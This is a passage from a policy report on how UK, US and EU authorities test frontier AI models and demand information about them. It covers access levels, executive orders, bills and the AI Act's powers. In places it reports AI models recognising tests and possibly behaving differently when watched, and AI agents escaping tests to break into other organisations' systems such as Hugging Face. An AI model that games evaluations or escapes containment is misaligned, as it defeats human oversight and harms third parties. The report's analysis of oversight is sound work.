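
Successes are therefore more reliable evidence than failures. A model that completes a 32-step attack is capable of one, unless it exploited a mistake in the cyber range. A model that fails may still be capable of the attack, and one that behaves impeccably during testing may still misbehave elsewhere.

Deeper access helps testers deal with models that recognize when they are being tested. Testers can search the reasoning traces for remarks about being tested, though a model may recognize a test without writing anything about it. With access to activations, they can look for the recognition directly and try to suppress it. They can also make the test more realistic and check whether the results change. An institute limited to ordinary queries could use only this last method, and it would struggle to tell whether the model still recognized the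 more realistic test.

### What the institute must take on trust

AISI has to rely largely on developers to tell it how they use their models in-house, because even the deepest access to a model cannot show this. On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister about companies using AI to build their next models. The institute published the letter as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

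According to Inc. Russia's detailed summary, the letter draws on three years of the institute's research and on data shared by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. At Anthropic, Claude did the main part of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was overseeing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

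Many of these figures come from the companies' own assessments, as the letter acknowledges, and not all of them are confidential. Anthropic had published the 26% figure in September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The institute contributed by combining such figures with its own research and judging what they meant. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors concluded that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They believed that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, but described themselves as highly uncertain.

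The letter also suggests that testing models just before release is becoming less adequate. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the directors warned that companies increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. The institute planned to address this with draft voluntary standards for monitoring frontier models, being open about automated research and managing risks.

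Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and called for international guardrails. Expert analysis clearly reached the head of government quickly, but it is harder to say how much the institute's confidential knowledge contributed.

### Washington asks to go first

In September 2026 it emerged that the institute's access also depended on the US government. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before allies received the models, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. Politico first reported the request, according to Mint's *White House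 wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Anthropic had not given the institute access to its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and said that only a set of US organisations had access at first. Koopman writes that the company appears to have followed the request. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The two cases are compatible if the US government only wanted to test models first, since it could have finished testing Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release.

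Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, had already written to a parliamentary committee about the missing model. In the letter, which Mint quotes, he argued that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a reasonable defence of the trend estimates. If several companies reach similar abilities at about the same time, the institute can miss one model and still know roughly how capable the industry's models are. But testing other models is a poor substitute for testing Mythos 5.1, because Astra's results cannot show whether Anthropic's safeguards work.

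On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, repeated the news and added that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. If the *Telegraph* is right, the interruption was brief, but Britain had no legal means of ending it, even though it had done nothing to cause it.

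### Parliament asks for legal powers

Several groups had already argued that voluntary access was inadequate. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called for a regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that regulators could not test AI systems before release or block the release of dangerous ones, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

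The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed proposal in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind in October about matters including their work with AISI. It praised the institute but listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. It warned that a company that cooperates only by choice can still hold back an unreleased model, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing if it disagrees with the government about a model's safety.

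Access alone would not have let AISI act on the Mythos Preview result if Anthropic had dismissed it. The committee therefore wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training or testing, and delay or prohibit deployment. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access", and a material change to a system would trigger a new assessment. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, using technical evidence from AISI.

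Keeping the institute separate from the regulator makes sense because company engineers may speak more freely to researchers than to officials who can stop a launch, and AISI could keep its existing relationships. But if the regulator acts on AISI's findings, a developer will soon learn that helping the institute can delay a product, and it might then provide only what the law requires. The law's definition of "meaningful access" would then matter a great deal, since a company could satisfy a loose definition by allowing only ordinary queries.

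A British law would also have trouble reaching foreign companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. In ITPro's report, Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, suggests making transparency a condition of doing business in Britain, and Parliament could do the same for access. That would give developers a strong reason to cooperate over products they want to sell there, but much less reason to share a model they keep for their own use in California. If the US government ordered a developer not to share a model, the company would probably leave the British market rather than break American rules.

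Prime Minister Andy Burnham came closest to answering the committee on 30 November, when he gave evidence to MPs. In the transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he sets out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. Under independent verification, outside experts would check how developers manage risks, and might work inside the companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee and published the transcript, replied that the principles echoed many in the committee's report.

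They are much less specific about compelling companies. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. It planned to seek an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. An agreement that included the United States could deal with the problem that a British law cannot, but Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November.

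## US reporting rules and testing agreements

Most frontier developers are American, so the US government has legal powers over them that Britain lacks. In 2024, the US government required some of them to answer questions about their models. President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025, and the government has since relied mainly on voluntary testing agreements.

### Compulsory reports under a defence law

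Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful AI models. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information on whether American industry can support national defence. On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), officials wanted information about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies, including their safety testing.

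That September the bureau proposed a rule that would make the reports quarterly (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to report if it was training a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, or planned to within six months. It would also have to report a computing cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its peak, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or just under 12 days, to train a model at the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, and at 40 percent of it the same run would take about 29 days. Officials would therefore have learned from the cluster reports which companies could train a reportable model in about a month, including any that had not announced plans to do so.

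A company planning to start a large training run in September would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April, because the April notice covered everything planned up to 15 October. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. Officials could have had complete answers by early summer, before the training began. A register of models about to be released would give officials much less warning.

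The questions had to cover the company's training plans, its ownership of the model weights, how it protected the weights and the training process, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. The bureau particularly wanted to know whether models could help people without state backing to make biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy themselves. The bureau could add any other question about safety or national security.

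Under the proposed rule, the bureau could demand almost any non-public information but could not delay a model or require a change, which gave it about half of what Wills means by supervision. The Defense Production Act allows more intrusive methods than the bureau proposed, including inspecting companies' premises and taking sworn testimony, so officials could in principle have questioned engineers as well as read what their employer wrote.

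Because the rules relied on a defence law, the bureau had to justify its questions by the needs of the defence industry. This was easy for cybersecurity, since the armed forces cannot rely on a model that an enemy could tamper with. For tests of self-replication, the bureau argued that the results would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counteract dangerous capabilities. This justification was rather indirect, and a company that resented the question might have challenged it.

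The reporting burden on companies looks small. The bureau estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If 15 had shared the work equally, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

It is hard to tell what officials learned from the 2024 survey. The Act forbids them to publish the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. The bureau's estimate of "between zero and 15" is also strangely wide, given that it had surveyed the industry earlier that year. It cited a public count by the research organisation Epoch AI to support its claim that its model threshold was above all or virtually all models in use. The bureau may simply have been protecting what the companies had told it.

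Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, a little over three months after the public comment period on the proposed rule closed. This ended the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. A later president could use the Act to demand the same information without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. Officials also lost the chance to compare each company's plans with what it built a year later, and a new scheme would have to start that record from nothing.

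### Agreements with five developers

The Commerce Department also tests models itself. It created the US AI Safety Institute under Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that in September 2026 Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

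Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that these gave the government access to major new models before and after public release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Meta was not among them. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

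Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards turned off. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part in testing, and they give regular feedback through a task force called TRAINS. Their expertise helps because an AI specialist who gets a model to write instructions for a weapon might not know whether they would work. A government weapons scientist might spot an error immediately, but only because of secret research. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where the scientist could use that knowledge.

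Companies have much the same reasons to sign as in Britain. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the work includes testing the company's frontier models and assessing their safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI lists voluntary product improvements among the aims of its agreements, but companies have no stated obligation to act on findings they reject.

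### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump's main order on frontier models gave the leading role to security agencies. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, appears in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave three bodies 60 days to set up a testing process: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The process works as follows:

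1. The agencies build a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that standard.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
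4. The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order does not mention CAISI, which had announced a month earlier that it was industry's main point of contact for such testing. The agencies must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through CAISI's parent body, but the NSA makes the decision.

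The 30-day period applies to the release of a model to recipients such as power companies, not to its public release. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March and the government used the full period, a power company could receive it on 31 March and the public at some later date. The order sets no minimum gap between those two releases. The government may also get less than 30 days, since the period is a maximum.

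Another part of the order offers a more promising way to use the results. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software vulnerabilities, confirm them and decide which to fix first. If a model found a flaw in the software that runs water pumps, the clearinghouse could get a fix to the utilities before criminals had an equally capable model. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

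The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerously good at biology. The access period also ends with a planned release to trusted partners, so officials would have no date to count back from if a company kept a model for its own use. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow and the review may be too short. Developers that do take part may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results.

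Section 3 explicitly rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. In practice, the government has been less restrained than this suggests. The same briefing refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and contrasts this with the order's voluntary approach. The White House's September request that developers hold models back from Britain was also presented as existing policy. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That seems fair if companies believe that refusing a request would bring a harsher response, though a licensing law would give them much more certainty because it would at least state what they had to do to get a licence.

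### Secret tests and secret rules

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official as saying that the agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, but they did not publish it. The next day, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the government was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". The framework was still unpublished by mid-October. As Conner explains, this left open which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other foreign governments.

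There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knows the exact exercises can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score is then weak evidence of ability. Foreign intelligence services might also use a published threshold to identify the models most worth stealing. And some of the best tests would draw on information the government cannot disclose, such as an unrepaired flaw in military software or a technique its own hackers use. The NSA can compare a model with skilled state hackers, which is far more useful for defence planning than a score on public exercises.

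Some people who work on AI policy welcomed the order for similar reasons. The policy organisation IAPS described frontier AI as a national security challenge and the order as a start on the institutions needed to manage it. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

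The government could publish the framework, including the procedure, the deadlines, the number of models tested and the kinds of harm it looks for, without revealing any of the exercises. Small developers could then work out whether the rules applied to them. Publication would also help Congress judge whether the process was working, although members with clearances could learn more in private.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that secrecy might hide errors, because the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. If a bug made a test exercise impossible to solve, the agency could wrongly conclude that a dangerous model was below the threshold. Liu also objects that there are no published criteria for trusted partners, so a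 hospital group that wanted early access would not know how to qualify.

Under Liu's remedy, the tests would stay classified, but the Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners. The assessors would probably catch technical errors. The proposal would do less about pressure from the government, since the assessors would depend for much of their work on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

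### Whether the expertise lasts

Turnover at the Commerce Department's testing center shows how fragile a government's expertise can be. The center got a director in April 2026, but he was gone within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). His replacement resigned after a few months. By November, the head of the center's parent institute was also serving as its acting director.

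The center had also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. This request suggests that at least one developer finds the testing useful, although a company might also prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator with powers over it.

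Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics worried that political appointees could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because an office close to the president can get a warning to the right people quickly, but its staff may hesitate to send one he does not want to hear.

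Some knowledge should survive these changes. The center's staff can keep their test methods and the records of more than 40 evaluations, so a new director could compare the next model with earlier ones. Classified work can also attract experts who could not otherwise use what they know. But if experienced staff leave, their successors may have scores without understanding how the testers got them, and nobody outside the center can explain it to them.

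Secrecy also prevents outside criticism of the center's methods. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that tests of AI agents often looked only at the final result. An agent asked to book a flight might book the right one but make a serious mistake along the way, which testers would find only by examining every step. If the center's unpublished tests have the same defect, researchers like Kapoor cannot point it out. Nor can a state regulator or a hospital deciding whether to use a model learn from the center's unpublished reports.

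Bank examiners have built up decades of expertise while working in confidence, which suggests that secrecy alone does not prevent a government from developing it. But examiners have legal powers and permanent teams, while CAISI has depended on agreements that companies can decline. Those agreements also changed with the administration, as CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. CAISI's instability threatens its expertise more than the classification of its tests does, and secrecy makes that instability harder for outsiders to notice.

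### Bills to make testing compulsory

By December 2026 several members of Congress wanted to replace the voluntary system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would instead build on the NSA's role. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act focuses on incidents and emergency powers (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

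| Bill | How the government would learn about a model | Power over the model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA review before release, lasting 30 days with a possible 30 more | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | Introduced 10 November; before two House committees |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or external use | Commerce secretary can block release | Discussion draft |
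| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations assess models | Developer needs approval before release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations assess models | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Original Republican co-author not on the new version |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies report serious incidents within 15 days | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | Before a House committee |

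The American AI Security Act is the closest to Trump's order, but it would make the voluntary parts compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA the model along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, and a substantially modified model would need another review. If the government failed to finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from endless delay, but if the NSA were short of staff, a model could be released without a completed review after a wait of at most 60 days.

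The SAFE AI Act would build the most expertise within government, because government employees would run the tests and see how the companies work. Under the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, officials would learn much of what they know from other organisations' assessments. This approach is cheaper and quicker to start, but officials would still need enough skill to recognise a poor assessment. The SAFE AI Act also covers models that companies use only internally, which Trump's order largely leaves out.

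Its weakness is delay. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, other than the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders, which could be used almost immediately. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as the British institute estimated in May, it would grow about fourteenfold in that time. Officials would then be designing the first tests for models very different from those they could examine when they started.

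The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, although Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. Broader reporting requirements would fix this, and the revised FRONTIER Act may add some. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revised act would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build new models.

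The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then must start again. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is comfortably enough to pass a bill in the House, but most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so they would need at least four Republicans there. Overriding a Trump veto with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House, including about 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including about 11. Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

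A narrower reporting duty could come from the administration itself. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October to coordinate AI policy. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force is considering mandatory incident reports from AI developers. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. Incident reports would cover what had already gone wrong, but they would not replace the advance notice of training runs that the government gave up in 2025.

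## The EU AI Office's powers to demand information

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand documents and model access from developers of general-purpose AI models, and to fine those that refuse. Its AI Office does most of this work under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Developers' duties began a year earlier, and during that year the Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials question developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission still describes these talks as a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Bank examiners also settle most problems without a formal order.

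### What developers send without an investigation

Under Article 53, the developer of any general-purpose model must write technical documentation for the AI Office and for businesses that build on the model. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those that are very capable or have a large effect on the EU market. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack.

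A developer must also notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of these models. Officials can therefore learn that a model exists before anyone outside the company uses it, which is much of what proposed model registers were meant to achieve.

The law does not specify what a good risk assessment looks like, so the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that does. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A summary of the Code on Mondaq, which carries law firms' briefings, describes what signatories prepare for the Office.

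| Document | Main contents | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | How the developer assesses and reduces risk, how much risk it accepts and why, who is responsible | Review at least once a year, or sooner after a serious incident |
| Model report | The model's capabilities, why the developer judged each risk acceptable, what would change that judgement | Before the model goes on the market |
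| Serious incident report | When and where the incident happened, and the harm it caused | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Technical documentation | How the developer built the model and what it can do | On request, generally within 14 days |

The model report is probably the most useful of these, because the developer has to state in advance what would make a risk unacceptable. For example, a report might accept the risk of cyberattacks because the model cannot complete a full simulated attack. If an updated version later completes one, the developer's reasoning no longer supports the release, and officials can point this out without first having to agree on a standard of safety. But the developer writes the report and chooses the tests, so officials may need other evidence to find out that the reasoning no longer holds.

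### One inquiry from start to finish

A developer might tell the Office that its new model cannot break into a company's network without human help, and a security firm might then publish evidence that it can.

The Office would probably raise this in its regular talks with the developer. If the answers were evasive, the Commission could send a formal request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows a request to cover the documentation the developer already has to keep and any other information the Commission needs to assess the developer's compliance with the Act. In this case officials could ask for the result of every test run, the transcripts of the failed attacks and an account of the tools the testers gave the model. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

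Because this power is tied to compliance, it is narrower than that of a bank examiner, who may ask for any report the bank produces. The difference may be small in practice, because a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is broad enough to justify most questions about safety. Officials would find it harder to justify questions about a company's research strategy or plans for models it has not begun to build.

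Article 91 also lets the company's lawyers answer for it, although the company remains responsible for what they send. This is very different from asking several engineers the same question and comparing their answers. The Financial Express reported that regulators could interview employees during investigations, but a law firm's briefing on Mondaq traces that power to Article 75a, which covers AI systems and not the models they are built on. The Office could use Article 75a to interview people about a product such as ChatGPT and inspect OpenAI's premises, because OpenAI makes both the product and the model. It would have neither power in an inquiry into the model alone, and a company could object if officials used questions about a product to find out about an unreleased model.

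Article 92, as published on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Office test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, a body of national representatives. The Office can do this if the answers to an information request were insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The second ground means it does not have to suspect a breach before it tests a model.

The Commission set out how far its access can go in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. It can ask for:

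- ordinary queries through a programming interface
- the source code and the model weights
- the servers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have

On paper, this goes at least as far as the deepest access that Britain's AI Security Institute might negotiate. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and the developer may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation. In the Lyon case, officials could reasonably ask for a version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

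The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of the testers' activity. Otherwise the company could see the test exercises and train its next model on them. Officials still need a way to confirm that the logging is off, which may be difficult on a system the company runs.

The Commission can have independent experts carry out the evaluation. When choosing them, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict exclusion could rule out many of the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models, because they gained it by working for the companies that make them.

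### Fines, and the alternative to fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million.

The same maximum fine applies to a breach of the safety duties themselves, so a developer that expected an evaluation to go very badly might be tempted to refuse it and risk the fine. The Commission's better threat is to keep the model off the market. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the implementing regulation, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can also block a model before opening formal proceedings, based on a prima facie finding that the developer has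 broken the law.

The regulation also normally gives the Commission five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years from the breach. If a developer concealed a failed test in July 2026, the deadline would be July 2031. A request in November 2026 would move it to November 2031, and further requests could extend it to July 2036, or later if the case went to court. The long period helps the AI Office because it is still hiring engineers, and staff who join in 2029 may notice something in a document that their predecessors missed.

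### The first requests

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests, so the date of 29 August given in the law firm's briefing on Mondaq is too late. That date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, who wrote about the inquiries on the weekend of 29 August (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

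Accounts of who received them also differ. The Mondaq briefing says that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright alone. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen said in October that the safety questions went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about 20. These figures fit what the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters. In TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, his "more than 30" is the total for both subjects.

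The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The copyright questions covered how companies comply with copyright law and what data they used for training. According to Mondaq, the copyright questions went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Developers therefore have a good reason to stay in the dialogues, since those that avoid them can expect a formal letter.

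Along with its questions, the Commission sent companies guidance on how an external evaluation should work. Virkkunen explained that models had become so advanced that assessing them required a lot of expertise and enough time. The Commission was thus partly using the requests to tell developers what it expects. This makes the replies slightly harder to interpret, because a company that reads the guidance first may describe its past testing in the Commission's preferred terms.

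The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. None of the five developers that have testing agreements with the US government is Chinese, so full answers from the Chinese companies would give the Commission information that the US government cannot get through those agreements.

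Putting the same questions to about 10 developers also lets officials compare the companies' answers, a method that bank examiners rely on. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had replied and that the Office was analysing their answers, but the Commission had not announced any findings by early December.

### Questions about the escaped agents

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, according to remarks Virkkunen made to journalists in Lisbon, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. The questions were about incidents in which the companies' AI agents had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. Both companies had told the Commission about the July incidents before making them public. Virkkunen said the Office had received incident reports since then but still lacked an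 overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press.

The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and where the EU was affected. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report by the news site Rapporteur that the Commission also wanted to know whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Monitoring could get harder for months without causing an incident, so an incident form would be unlikely to reveal the problem, but a regulator that can write its own questions can ask about it early.

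Virkkunen also said that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and legal powers help less with this problem. If a developer kept no record of an agent's actions, the AI Office can use a request to find out that the record is missing, but not what the agent did. The August questions about monitoring may therefore be more valuable than the November questions about particular incidents, because better records would make the next incident easier to investigate.

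Whether the AI Act applies to models still in testing is also disputed. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some legal experts think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

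The official's reading lets officials investigate the July breach, but it is a poor basis for learning about danger in advance. The rules would cover an agent that escaped but not one that almost did, even if the weakness in the developer's controls was the same. This reading is also hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission about a model under development, and with the Code's requirement to assess a model before it goes on sale. A developer could argue that those duties are narrow exceptions. The Commission could answer that a risk assessment would be of little use if it had to leave out what happened during testing.

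The courts may have to decide. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. Its unnamed sources acknowledged that the Act exempts research activities but said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. They also dated the Commission's questions to October, a month earlier than Virkkunen did. Her account is more direct, although the Commission may have made an earlier approach.

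Formal proceedings would add little to officials' powers to gather information, because the implementing regulation already lets them request information and test models beforehand. Proceedings are mainly a step towards a fine. Once the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the company can see the case file and has at least 21 days to respond. Developers may become more guarded at this stage, and lawyers may reply in place of the engineers who earlier explained problems in technical dialogues. The Office would have stronger evidence for its case, but developers might tell it less about problems it had not yet thought to ask about.

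### Outside experts and whistleblowers

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent AI experts who advise the Office and national regulators, can help officials decide what to ask. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The panel can prompt both of the main steps in an inquiry. If it needs information for its work, it can submit a reasoned request, and the Commission may then send the developer an Article 91 demand. It can also issue a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation under Article 92.

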